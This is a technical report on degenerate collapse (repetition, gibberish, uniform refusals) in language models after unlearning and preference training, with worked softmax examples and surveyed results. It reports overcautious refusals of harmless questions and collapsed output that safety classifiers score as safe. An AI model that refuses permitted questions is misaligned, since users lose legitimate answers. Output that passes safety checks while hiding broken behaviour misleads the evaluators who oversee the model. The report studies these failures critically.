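# Degenerate collapse in language models during safety fine-tuning: causes, detection and prevention

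## What collapse looks like and which safety training can cause it

After training a large language model on a huge body of text, developers usually train it further to make it safer, for instance so that it stops giving dangerous instructions or forgets private data it has memorised. This further training, called fine-tuning, sometimes breaks the model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct at first answered "Athens" when asked which city the Acropolis is in. After the researchers trained it to forget what it knew about twenty invented authors, it answered the same question with only "always always always always".

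In degenerate collapse, a model that used to give useful text gives repetitive, nonsensical or uniform output after safety training. Language models also loop for other reasons, so a looping answer is evidence of collapse only if the same model, sampled in the same way, wrote sensibly before the training. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a 2020 measurement, with no safety training involved, in which 73.66% of continuations ended in repetition when the model always took the likeliest next piece of text. Researchers have no settled name for the failure. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic collapse" for a drastic loss of usefulness during unlearning, with gibberish as the visible sign.

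### Forms of collapse

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) prints small models' answers after several unlearning methods, and these show most forms of collapse. In the crudest form, the model repeats one token. Asked about the friend who travelled to India with Steve Jobs, one model wrote "space space space" until the output ended. Other models loop over a whole sentence. Asked who makes the Challenger muscle car (Dodge), one named Chevrolet, added "but actually the correct answer is", began the sentence again with Pontiac, and continued this way. Others produce fragments, such as a lone "The" or "in the year of the in the in in".

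Nonsense can also be fluent. One model, asked about the launch pad of the space shuttle Challenger, replied that space is not the only frontier where space and time are relative, then moved on to quantum mechanics. One of Li and colleagues' own improved methods produced a half-fluent example, a sentence about an author's language that starts grammatically but breaks down into "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language". The line between error and collapse is blurry in such cases. A wrong answer in good English is an ordinary error, and after unlearning it may be what the developers hoped for. It becomes collapse when the text no longer has any sensible relation to the question.

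In the last form of collapse, the model gives the same refusal to every question. This form is the hardest to recognise because each refusal reads well on its own. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes refusals in safety-trained models as a narrow set of near-identical answers that depend on little in the prompt beyond a rough signal of harm. The paper compares three training targets: one fixed refusal, one fixed and irrelevant but fluent sentence, and safety answers written for each prompt. Models learned the fixed refusal much as they learned the irrelevant sentence, as a string to produce whatever the input. Training on answers written for each prompt did not reduce the output to a single string. A stock refusal to a dangerous request is not a failure, but one of the models in Peleg and colleagues' collection was "unable to verify" the year of the shuttle Challenger's first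 flight, a harmless fact that the original model had given correctly.

### How far it spreads, and whether anyone meant it

Global collapse affects all prompts. Li and colleagues tested their collapsed model on questions about fictional authors it was meant to forget, fictional authors it was meant to remember, real authors, and world facts. The example outputs they print for all four categories are "always always". Local collapse affects only the prompts that the safety training targeted. The model still works on other prompts, so a casual user may never notice.

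Safety training can target something other than what the developers intended. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations, the internal numerical states it computes while processing text, towards a random vector whenever the unwanted topic comes up. Peleg and colleagues used it to make a model forget the Challenger disaster of 1986, then asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", about the car, the ocean trench and the word's spelling. All ten answers were gibberish. When the same questions were written with a small "c", the model gave plausible, though often wrong, answers. Its general knowledge score fell from 86% to 84%. The training data had contained "Challenger" only in material to be forgotten, and the model had apparently learned to filter on that spelling rather than on the topic.

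RMU also shows why accidental collapse needs to be distinguished from incoherence that developers intend. When a model trained with RMU writes scrambled text about the disaster, the method is working as designed, but the same kind of text about a muscle car is an accident. The two outputs look alike, so telling them apart requires knowing the prompt and what the developers intended. Peleg and colleagues object even to intended incoherence, because nobody controls what such a model will write. Some of the answers they collected made false and damaging claims about real people.

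### The quantities that training changes

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities add up to one, so when one token loses probability, others gain it. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The Acropolis is in", with scores of 4 for "Athens", 2 for "Rome" and 0 for "always". The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

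The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. For "Athens", the loss is −ln 0.867, or 0.14. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Training changes the model's adjustable numbers in gradient steps. The gradient is a list of how steeply the loss rises as each number increases, and a step moves each number slightly against its slope, scaled by a setting called the learning rate. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the step, so the loss rises instead. If the three scores are the adjustable numbers and the learning rate is 1, an ascent step on "Athens" lowers its score by 0.133 and raises "Rome" by 0.117 and "always" by 0.016. Most of the lost probability goes to "Rome", which was already the second most likely word.

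Two further measures describe the whole probability distribution. KL divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), measures how far the trained model's probabilities *p* have moved from the probabilities *q* of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 1.10 for three equally likely tokens and near zero when one token has almost all the probability.

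| | Original model | After one ascent step | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Athens" | 0.867 | 0.837 | 0.002 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.117 | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "always" | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.997 |
| Loss on "Athens" | 0.14 | 0.18 | 6.21 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.004 | 4.11 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The last column shows an invented collapsed state. More ascent steps on three separate scores would put nearly all the probability on "Rome". In a real network the tokens share parameters, so most of the probability can end up on a word unrelated to the question. Low entropy alone does not prove collapse, because a model that correctly puts nearly all its probability on "Athens" also has low entropy.

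### Four kinds of safety training

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The forget set contains the data to be unlearned, and the retain set contains the data on which the model should still perform well. TOFU, the benchmark behind the "always" example, has twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and its forget set covers two, ten or twenty authors. The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent on the forget set.

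The standard for successful unlearning is a model retrained from the start without the forget set. Retraining is feasible in small experiments but too expensive for a large commercial model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 above $100 million. Lu and colleagues asked models which book by an invented novelist most shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book. The retrained model, which had not been trained on text about the novelist, made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A collapsed model wrote "keen keen keen keen".

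They then computed the log-likelihood of each answer (the prediction loss with its sign reversed) under the original model. It was −0.0074 for the right title, −0.9984 for the invented one and −1.5005 for "keen keen". An unlearning method that only lowers the log-likelihood therefore favours the gibberish over the invented title, which is the behaviour it is supposed to imitate.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate model to score the answers, and measures the change in each answer's likelihood against a reference model.

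Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses human comparisons between answers to train a reward model, a network that reads a text and returns a single number. If the reward model scores one answer two points above another, the implied probability that a person prefers the first is 0.88. The language model is then trained to maximize this reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the reference model. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) explains that without the penalty, the best possible strategy is to put all probability on the single text with the highest score.

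Adversarial training trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or offer a safe alternative, even when the requests have been altered to get past its refusals. Some variants perturb the model's activations instead of the prompt. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) warns that too strong a perturbation distorts internal states throughout the network and may degrade the output generally.

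### Model collapse and mode collapse

Degenerate collapse is easily confused with model collapse, which Hodel and West (2025) define in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* as the decline in performance and output quality when models train repeatedly on their own outputs. They ran ten such rounds on two families of small models. A single model trained on its own text did best for the first two or three rounds, then quickly became worse at predicting real text than groups of models that shared their output. Model collapse can end up looking just like degenerate collapse. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (2024), the older model GPT-2 consistently ended up producing repetitive sequences. But model collapse comes from errors that build up in the training data, and no safety objective is involved.

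Mode collapse is a loss of variety in text that is still fluent. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues found that it led some of their models to produce apologetic refusals, stray platitudes at the end of every answer, and messages presented as coming from a technology company's support team. In a training run without the KL penalty, the reward reached its highest level but the answers became very similar. With the penalty, the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower.

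Papers use the term "mode collapse" loosely. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it for nonsense and endlessly repeated strings, which this report calls degenerate collapse. Mode collapse can also turn into degenerate collapse. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for rewriting sentences to make them hard for software to translate. Its version of a joke about Guinness losing its cool was still good English at step 500. After step 2,000 its rewrites converged on a few constructions. By step 2,500 it was writing "high-five to that", and by step 3,000 it wrote hardly anything but "high-five". A model that refuses every request in the same polite sentence shows both kinds of collapse.

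### Why collapse matters for safety

A collapsed model is useless, at least on the affected prompts. A person would likely notice global collapse of the "always always" kind within a minute of conversation, so the greater danger is that automated tests will miss it. Safety tests mostly look for harmful content, and gibberish contains none, even if the model still has the knowledge it was meant to lose. On all three forgetting measures used by Li and colleagues, the broken model scored 0.00, the best possible result.

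Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-detoxification in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They studied knowledge editing, a method closely related to fine-tuning that changes selected parameters to suppress a harmful response, and tested edited models on fifty attack prompts. Unsafe answers largely disappeared, but three of the models, Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B, wrote almost nothing except repetition such as "Car. Car. Car.", which safety classifiers typically classify as safe. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. Stronger editing generally led to fewer unsafe answers and more repetition, so a developer who tuned the settings on the safety score alone would push the model towards collapse.

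Some evaluations score collapsed output as safe. The scoring instructions in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) reserve the best score for a response that declines, changes the subject or drifts "towards some unreadable symbols". *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal also looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation.

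Automated judges can also make the opposite error and mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. According to *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), a judge may mark a short, incoherent or repetitive response as unsafe. The study therefore counts an answer as harmful only if the judge marks it unsafe and the text is coherent.

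## Unlearning by raising the loss on unwanted text

Developers who use gradient ascent on the forget set hope to end up close to the retrained model. Many later unlearning methods also include a gradient ascent step. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, point out that gradient ascent starts a new path from the point where training ended, rather than running the original training backwards. Nothing makes that path stop at a model that has forgotten only the forget set.

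### Why gradient ascent does not stop

For a question *x* and its answer *y* from the forget set, gradient ascent minimises

*L*_GA = average over the forget set of log π(*y*|*x*)

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives the whole answer *y* after the question *x*. The ordinary prediction loss has a floor, because it reaches zero when the probability reaches one. The reversed loss has none. Cutting the probability of an answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by 4.6, and cutting it again to 0.0001% lowers it by another 4.6, although the model had stopped giving that answer long before.

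A missing floor would do little harm if the steps became shorter along the way. Zhang and colleagues use a simple softmax classifier to show that they do not. The input *x* is a list of numbers, each label has its own list of weights θ, and the label's score is the product θ·*x*. For an example whose true label has probability *p*, the gradient of the reversed loss with respect to that label's weights is

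(1 − *p*) *x*

Ordinary training also scales each step by 1 − *p*, so the steps shrink to zero as the model learns the label. In gradient ascent, the steps are small while the model still gives the label a high probability and reach full size once that probability is near zero. From then on, every step lowers the label's score by the same amount, the learning rate times the squared length of *x*, for as long as training continues.

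Unlearning also damages predictions on other inputs, because the label's score depends on the same weights for every input. A full-size step with learning rate η changes the label's score on another input *x*′ by −η(*x*·*x*′). The change is larger when the two inputs overlap more, and it repeats at every step. A language model shares far more of its parameters between inputs than this classifier does, so training it to forget invented novelists can also ruin its answer to a question about the Acropolis.

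### A push that fades

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement. They started from DPO, which trains on a preferred and a rejected answer. A forget set contains only rejected answers, so they dropped the preferred one, which leaves

*L*_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))^β)

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning and β is a positive setting. As the probability of the unwanted answer goes to zero, this loss also goes to zero and not to minus infinity. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

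*W* = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The weight starts at 1, when the two models are identical, and falls as the answer becomes less likely.

| Probability of the answer relative to the original model | *W* with β = 1 | *W* with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | practically 0 | 0.02 |

With a very small β the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. The slow fade at β = 0.1 is less worrying than it looks, because π is the probability of a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, and so the ratio falls quickly. If each token of a 60-token answer becomes half as likely, the ratio is about 10⁻¹⁸ and *W* is 0.03.

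The three-word example about the Acropolis shows the difference, again with a learning rate of 1 and with β = 1.

| | Start | After 4 steps | After 8 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent: probability of "Athens" | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.008 | 0.00015 |
| Gradient ascent: drop in its score at the next step | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| NPO: probability of "Athens" | 0.867 | 0.627 | 0.115 | 0.060 |
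| NPO: drop in its score at the next step | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent and NPO barely differ for the first four steps. After eight steps, gradient ascent has in effect made the model unlearn the unwanted text, yet its gradient is larger than at any earlier step, while NPO's gradient is shrinking toward zero.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a two-label classifier with a single list of weights. They assume that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal, so any two overlap very little, and that there are no more examples than input dimensions. For *n* examples and *t* steps, the drift under gradient ascent grows in proportion to η*t*/√*n*. Under NPO it grows like √*n* · log(1 + *c*η*t*/*n*), where the constant *c* depends on β and the size of the inputs. Doubling the length of a long training run therefore doubles the drift under gradient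 ascent but adds a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

The theorem is narrower than the phrase "exponentially slower" suggests. It measures drift as the change in the model's scores on the forget examples, but collapse harms the model's performance on everything else. The near-orthogonal condition also excludes the overlap one would expect among twenty questions about the same author. Because a logarithm grows without limit, NPO slows the drift but does not stop it. Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence may be unavoidable, since unlearning is meant to undo earlier training.

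### The 2024 experiments with invented authors

Zhang and colleagues then compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, using the older model Llama-2-7B-chat. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and ten passes through the forget set. They measured forget quality by the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value above 0.05, which they count as meaningful forgetting, means the test detected no clear difference between the two. A separate score, model utility, measures general abilities and real-world knowledge.

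When researchers used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then dropped sharply. With 5% and 10%, it rose for a while without reaching 0.05, then fell to nearly zero as utility also fell. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without those authors, which answers questions about them in fluent but wrong sentences. It therefore fell when the model forgot so much that it wrote gibberish. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the peak came at a different time in each setting, and the researchers found no pattern.

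NPO reached a plateau after several passes and stayed there. At 5%, only the NPO variants exceeded 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

In the experiments, the KL divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, and only the models with moderate divergence still wrote proper sentences. This undercuts the idea, from some earlier work, of deliberately maximising that divergence.

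### What the retain loss adds

The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

*L*_RT = −(average over the retain set of log π(*y*|*x*))

Developers add a weighted retain loss to the forget loss, choosing the weight themselves. The retain loss is measured on answers the model should keep. Whenever forgetting changes one of those answers, the gradient of the retain loss pushes the model back toward it.

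Adding a retain loss cannot make gradient ascent safe. The retain loss never falls below zero, but the gradient ascent term can fall without limit, so their sum still has no lower bound. The retain loss also has a weak gradient while the retained answers remain likely, whereas gradient ascent keeps a strong gradient even on answers it has already removed. Zhang and colleagues observed the effect in a small artificial task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. Over 2,000 steps of gradient ascent, the model's behavior on the retained examples moved steadily away from that of a model retrained without the forgotten examples, with or without the retain loss. With negative preference optimization (NPO) and a retain loss, the model drifted slowly and then levelled off.

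In the TOFU experiments, the retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility, which surprised the researchers. On the 10% task, forget quality rose as they increased the loss's weight from 0 to 2 and fell from 2 to 5, while utility kept rising. They conjecture that the retained data preserve grammar and the usual shape of an answer, so that NPO removes mainly the facts. The model then writes the right kind of sentence with the wrong names in it, much as a retrained model would. With weights of 5 and 12, NPO's forget quality passed 0.05 even when they removed 50% and 90% of the authors, and utility stayed above 0.55.

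### Did NPO solve the problem?

The best results of 2024 therefore came from NPO with a retain loss, but several later tests used NPO alone. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, used it to remove 5% of the TOFU authors, and utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They also used MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. In both cases, NPO alone reduced measured knowledge of the retained material to zero. Lu and colleagues also used NPO without a retain loss to remove 10% of the TOFU data, and measured how much of each reference answer the model still reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

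| Test of NPO | Retain loss | Retained performance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: TOFU, 5% | no | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Zhou and colleagues: MUSE news | no | 54.6 | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues: MUSE news | yes | 54.6 | 42.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues: MUSE books | no | 69.4 | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues: MUSE books | yes | 69.4 | 10.6 |
| Lu and colleagues: TOFU, 10%, Llama-2-7B | no | 0.90 | 0.32 |
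| Lu and colleagues: TOFU, 10%, Qwen3-8B | no | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The benchmarks use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row. On the news task, the retain loss prevented most of the damage to the model, but the model also kept much of the knowledge it should have lost. It still scored 45.0 on knowledge of the unwanted articles, compared with 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 for a retrained model. On the books task, the retain loss prevented little of the damage.

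A comparison by Lu and colleagues suggests that the retain loss can matter more than the choice between gradient ascent and NPO. On Llama-2-7B, plain gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 0.60 on the retained data, almost twice the score of NPO without one. On Qwen3-8B, NPO scored higher, at 0.64 against 0.35, but the gradient-ascent result varied widely between runs. NPO also erred on both models, leaving Llama-2-7B reproducing less of the unwanted answers than a retrained model would and Qwen3-8B reproducing much more.

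The learning rate may also contribute to the collapse. Lu and colleagues trained NPO for three passes at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the rate of the 2024 experiments. The two rates are not directly comparable, because they trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen network, and these usually need higher rates than the full network does. But even the lowest of the four rates they tried, 10⁻⁴, was ten times the 2024 rate. Longer training does not explain the collapse that Zhou and colleagues saw on TOFU. They trained for ten passes of six steps each, which is about as many steps as in the 2024 experiments, where training took ten passes in batches of 32. None of these comparisons varies only NPO's learning rate, so its contribution to the collapse is unknown.

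Results differ between laboratories even on the same task. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, gave each method a combined score for forgetting, retained knowledge and privacy, which is zero if any part is zero. NPO alone scored 0 on the news task, in agreement with Zhou and colleagues. On the books task it scored 0.717, so the model must have kept some of the knowledge it was meant to retain. With a retain loss, the model scored 30.3 for retained knowledge on the books task, compared with 10.6 in Zhou and colleagues' study. Both groups started from the same kind of model, a 7-billion-parameter network fine-tuned on Harry Potter.

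The number of training steps may explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues also tested a variant of NPO that seeks parameter settings where small changes make little difference. On the books task, the model's utility fell to nearly zero as training continued, so the method could appear to preserve utility or destroy it, depending on when training stopped.

Together, these tests suggest that NPO delays collapse. With a suitable retain loss and a low learning rate, training can finish before the model collapses, but the NPO loss alone should not be expected to provide that protection.

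### A low probability is the wrong target

Lu and colleagues criticize NPO as much as gradient ascent for making low likelihood a goal, and they illustrate the objection with the "keen keen" example.

The example uses the original model to score what each finished model wrote, but during training both loss functions depend only on the probability of the correct answer. A model that writes "keen keen" and one that invents a title therefore get the same loss if they make the real title equally unlikely. The losses don't specifically reward gibberish, but nothing in the forget loss pushes a model back towards sensible text once it starts producing ungrammatical text.

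Their other argument is stronger. Lu and colleagues measured the probabilities that a retrained model assigns to the forgotten answers in TOFU and found that they spread over a wide range, so a very low probability is not the right goal for every answer. How likely an answer should be after unlearning depends on how well it can be predicted from the remaining data. A model that was never trained on text about a certain novelist may still predict the novelist's language from the country of birth, but it has little chance of predicting a book title. NPO cannot adjust for this variation, because its weight *W* compares the current model with the original one, and the original contains no information about what a retrained model would predict.

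Training the model to say "I don't know" avoids an objective with no lower bound, since it makes a chosen answer more likely instead of making an unwanted one less likely. In tests by Lu and colleagues, this method kept a score of 0.80 on the retained TOFU data and produced no gibberish. However, the resulting model does not behave like one retrained without the unwanted text, which would guess. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions. Lu and colleagues also note a privacy problem, because a stock refusal shows anyone who asks which people had their data removed.

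### When requests keep coming

Most experiments remove all the unwanted text at once. In practice, people and publishers would send removal requests over months or years, and each round of unlearning would start from the previous round's model. NPO's fading weight does not protect the model across rounds, because the new examples have not yet lost any probability and *W* starts again near 1.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, simulated such a sequence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten books, then removed one book at a time, ten from the first model and six from the second. After each removal they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and compared its continuation with the book's. Under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, the models suddenly lost their general abilities at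 a later step. Mistral with the retain loss had collapsed after the fourth book. NPO did not cause collapse, but it barely made Mistral forget anything, and the model's continuations stayed about as close to the books as those of the untouched model.

Dou and colleagues also tested a method without any gradient ascent. It first trains the model further on the unwanted book, in the ordinary way, and then subtracts the resulting change from the parameters:

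θ_new = θ_old − (θ_book − θ_old)

This method also collapsed, earlier on Mistral than on Llama, even though its training step uses a normal loss with a floor. A loss with no lower bound is therefore not the only cause of accumulated damage. Each subtraction also disturbs parameters that other abilities depend on, and these disturbances add up over successive requests.

Their own method keeps the subtraction but applies it only to parameters with a large gradient on the unwanted book. It also mixes in mismatched passages, so that the model learns wrong continuations as well as right ones before the subtraction. The method avoided sudden collapse, but it weakened the models' reasoning and conversation, and some books removed earlier resurfaced at later steps. When they removed the restriction to selected parameters, general ability declined more steeply with each book.

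Lu and colleagues have since made some progress, removing 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80 with a reinforcement-learning method. Its results on the unwanted data stayed close to those of a retrained model, and it kept a decent score on the rest. Five small rounds are still far from the steady stream of requests a commercial service would receive, and Shankar and colleagues listed repeated requests as an open problem in 2026.

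### Recent remedies

Much of the text in a forget set is harmless. In a sentence about where an author was born, the model may need to forget only the city's name, but gradient ascent and NPO also make it less likely to produce the sentence's grammar. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words in each TOFU answer and applied NPO to those words alone. Utility still fell by 74%, and the loss on the unmarked words also rose.

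They trace this to the softmax. A word becomes less likely if its own score falls or if other words' scores rise, and NPO does not distinguish between the two. Their replacement acts directly on the unwanted word's score and adds ordinary training on the harmless words. It kept 70% of the model's utility when they removed 10% of the authors, and more than 85% for smaller removals. It did worse on the MUSE news task. Without a retain loss, it wiped out the retained knowledge, as NPO did. With one, it kept 43.7 points of retained knowledge but also 54.7 of the 63.7 points it was supposed to reduce.

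Yan and colleagues instead change the direction of each step. They compute one gradient for forgetting, *g*_f, and another for retaining, *g*_r, and subtract from the first whatever part of it lies along the second:

*g*_f − (*g*_f·*g*_r / ‖*g*_r‖²) *g*_r

To a first approximation, a step along the remaining direction leaves the retain loss unchanged. On the books task, the full method scored 49.6 points on retained knowledge, compared with 32.6 without this correction. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for knowledge that the retain set represents.

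*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from image classification, where slightly blurring the target often improves training. The method groups each unwanted example with several harmless ones on a similar subject and spreads the training signal over the group. For a group of *K* examples and a smoothing rate *r*, the unwanted example gets the weight −(1 − *r*(*K* − 1)/*K*) and each harmless one gets −*r*/*K*. The model is trained to forget examples with negative weights and to learn those with positive weights. With *K* = 5 and *r* = −0.8, the unwanted text has a weight of −1.64 and each of the four harmless texts has a weight of +0.16. The forget term still has no floor, and in this example it is stronger than in plain gradient ascent, where the weight is −1, so any added stability has to come from the harmless texts.

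When Pang and colleagues removed 1% of the TOFU authors from the small model OPT-2.7B, forget quality was 0.05 with plain gradient ascent and 0.40 with the smoothed method. On Llama-2-7B it stayed at 0.007 unless GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless texts, which raised it to 0.27. On the MUSE news task, the smoothed method kept 1.9 of 55.2 points of retained knowledge. A model that has lost 96% of what it should know has collapsed by any ordinary standard, though Pang and colleagues count this as a success because plain gradient ascent kept none.

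Their Harry Potter experiment measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, on ordinary encyclopedia text. The original OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of 16. Plain gradient ascent raised it to about 10⁷¹, and the lowest value they report for the smoothed version is 670,000. Even that is far worse than chance, since a model guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of OPT's vocabulary, would have a perplexity of 50,000. Smoothing worked much better on Llama-2-7B, where it lowered perplexity from 47 to 11, close to the original 9.

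Lu and colleagues use a classifier's score instead of the likelihood of the unwanted answer. They first train a small classifier to recognise whose data a text most likely came from. The language model then writes its own answers to questions from the forget set, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the classifier no longer links those answers to the person whose data should be removed. The ideal score is zero for every example, so the method doesn't require knowing how unlikely each answer should become. In the "keen keen" case, the classifier gave 0.9998 to the original answer, 0.0061 to the retrained model's invented title and 0.2824 to the gibberish, so by this measure the invented title does rank better than the gibberish.

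On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the method brought the score on the unwanted data to 0.41, close to the retrained model's 0.38. The score on the retained data was 0.80, compared with 0.32 for NPO. In this small experiment, the method took about eight minutes, NPO took two and retraining took twenty. On a set of scientific abstracts, the method removed much less than it should have, leaving a score of 0.46 on the unwanted data, compared with 0.17 for a retrained model.

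The attribution reward itself probably does not prevent collapse, though. Lu and colleagues also ran their classifier on the output of the other methods. The model broken by gradient ascent, which wrote only gibberish, got an average attribution score of 0.013, while their own model got 0.324. Training is meant to minimise this score, so the collapsed model did far better by that measure, and the single "keen keen" example is misleading. The method has two other safeguards, a KL penalty on each update and a term that keeps the model close to the original on retained data. Lu and colleagues suggest that the second may explain why their models wrote less gibberish.

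## Why pushing down bad answers produces repetition

A model damaged by gradient ascent often repeats a single word rather than writing random ones. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offer an explanation based on the softmax. When training pushes down an output that is already unlikely, most of the probability moves to the output that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it can arise in any training that lowers the probability of particular outputs, including DPO.

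### One penalised token

Suppose a training step penalises token *y* by lowering log *p*_y. The slope of log *p*_y is 1 − *p*_y with respect to the token's own score and −*p*_j with respect to the score of any other token *j*. With learning rate η, the step changes the scores by

Δ*z*_y = −η(1 − *p*_y)

Δ*z*_j = +η*p*_j for every other token *j*

Each of the other tokens' scores rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The softmax then divides by a larger total, so a token whose score rose only a little can end up with a lower probability than before. The table shows this for four tokens with η = 1.

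| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Change in score when D is penalised | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability after one step against D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Probability after two steps against D | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Probability after one step against A instead | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

The first step against D raises A's probability by 0.103. D's probability was only 0.01 and falls by 0.008, so the other 0.095 comes from B and C, although the step did not penalise them.

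For small steps, the probability of an unpenalised token *i* changes by about

Δ*p*ᵢ ≈ η*p*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ + *p*_y − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ²)

so the token loses probability if *p*ᵢ is below Σⱼ *p*ⱼ² − *p*_y. At the start of the example this threshold is 0.53, and only A is above it. The sum of squares grows as the distribution becomes more peaked, so each step of squeezing prepares the next. The threshold is also higher when the penalised token is unlikely. If the step penalises A instead, the threshold is negative and every other token gains.

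Ren and Sutherland proved that, for a classifier with fixed input features, penalising a label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other label. In their calculation with 50 labels, penalising the most likely label raised the probability of the other likely ones, but penalising a label with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ raised the most likely label and lowered the rest, including some that had been fairly likely.

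### From a peaked distribution to a loop

A language model picks a token, adds it to the text and picks again. Suppose it has just written a ten-token phrase, and at each position the most likely next token is the one that repeats the phrase. If each of those tokens has a probability of 0.70, the whole phrase recurs about 3% of the time. At 0.89, the level A reached after two steps, it recurs 31% of the time, and at 0.99 it recurs 90% of the time. The model can leave the loop only by sampling a less likely token, and squeezing makes those tokens even less likely.

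Models that always choose the most likely token often loop even without safety training. A squeezed model approaches the same behaviour when it samples at random, because other tokens have little probability left. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives "The capital of China is the capital of China is the capital" as an example of what overly aggressive preference training can produce.

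The link between squeezing and loops is still a hypothesis. Ren and Sutherland measured how probability concentrated, not how often models repeated themselves. They mention that degenerate answers were less common after a training procedure designed to reduce squeezing, but give no count.

### Falling probabilities in DPO

DPO minimises

*L*_DPO = −log σ(β(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻))

where *r*⁺ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus its log-probability under the reference model, and *r*⁻ is the same difference for the rejected answer. β is a positive setting, and σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss depends only on the margin *r*⁺ − *r*⁻. Both answers can therefore become less likely while the loss improves, provided the rejected one falls faster.

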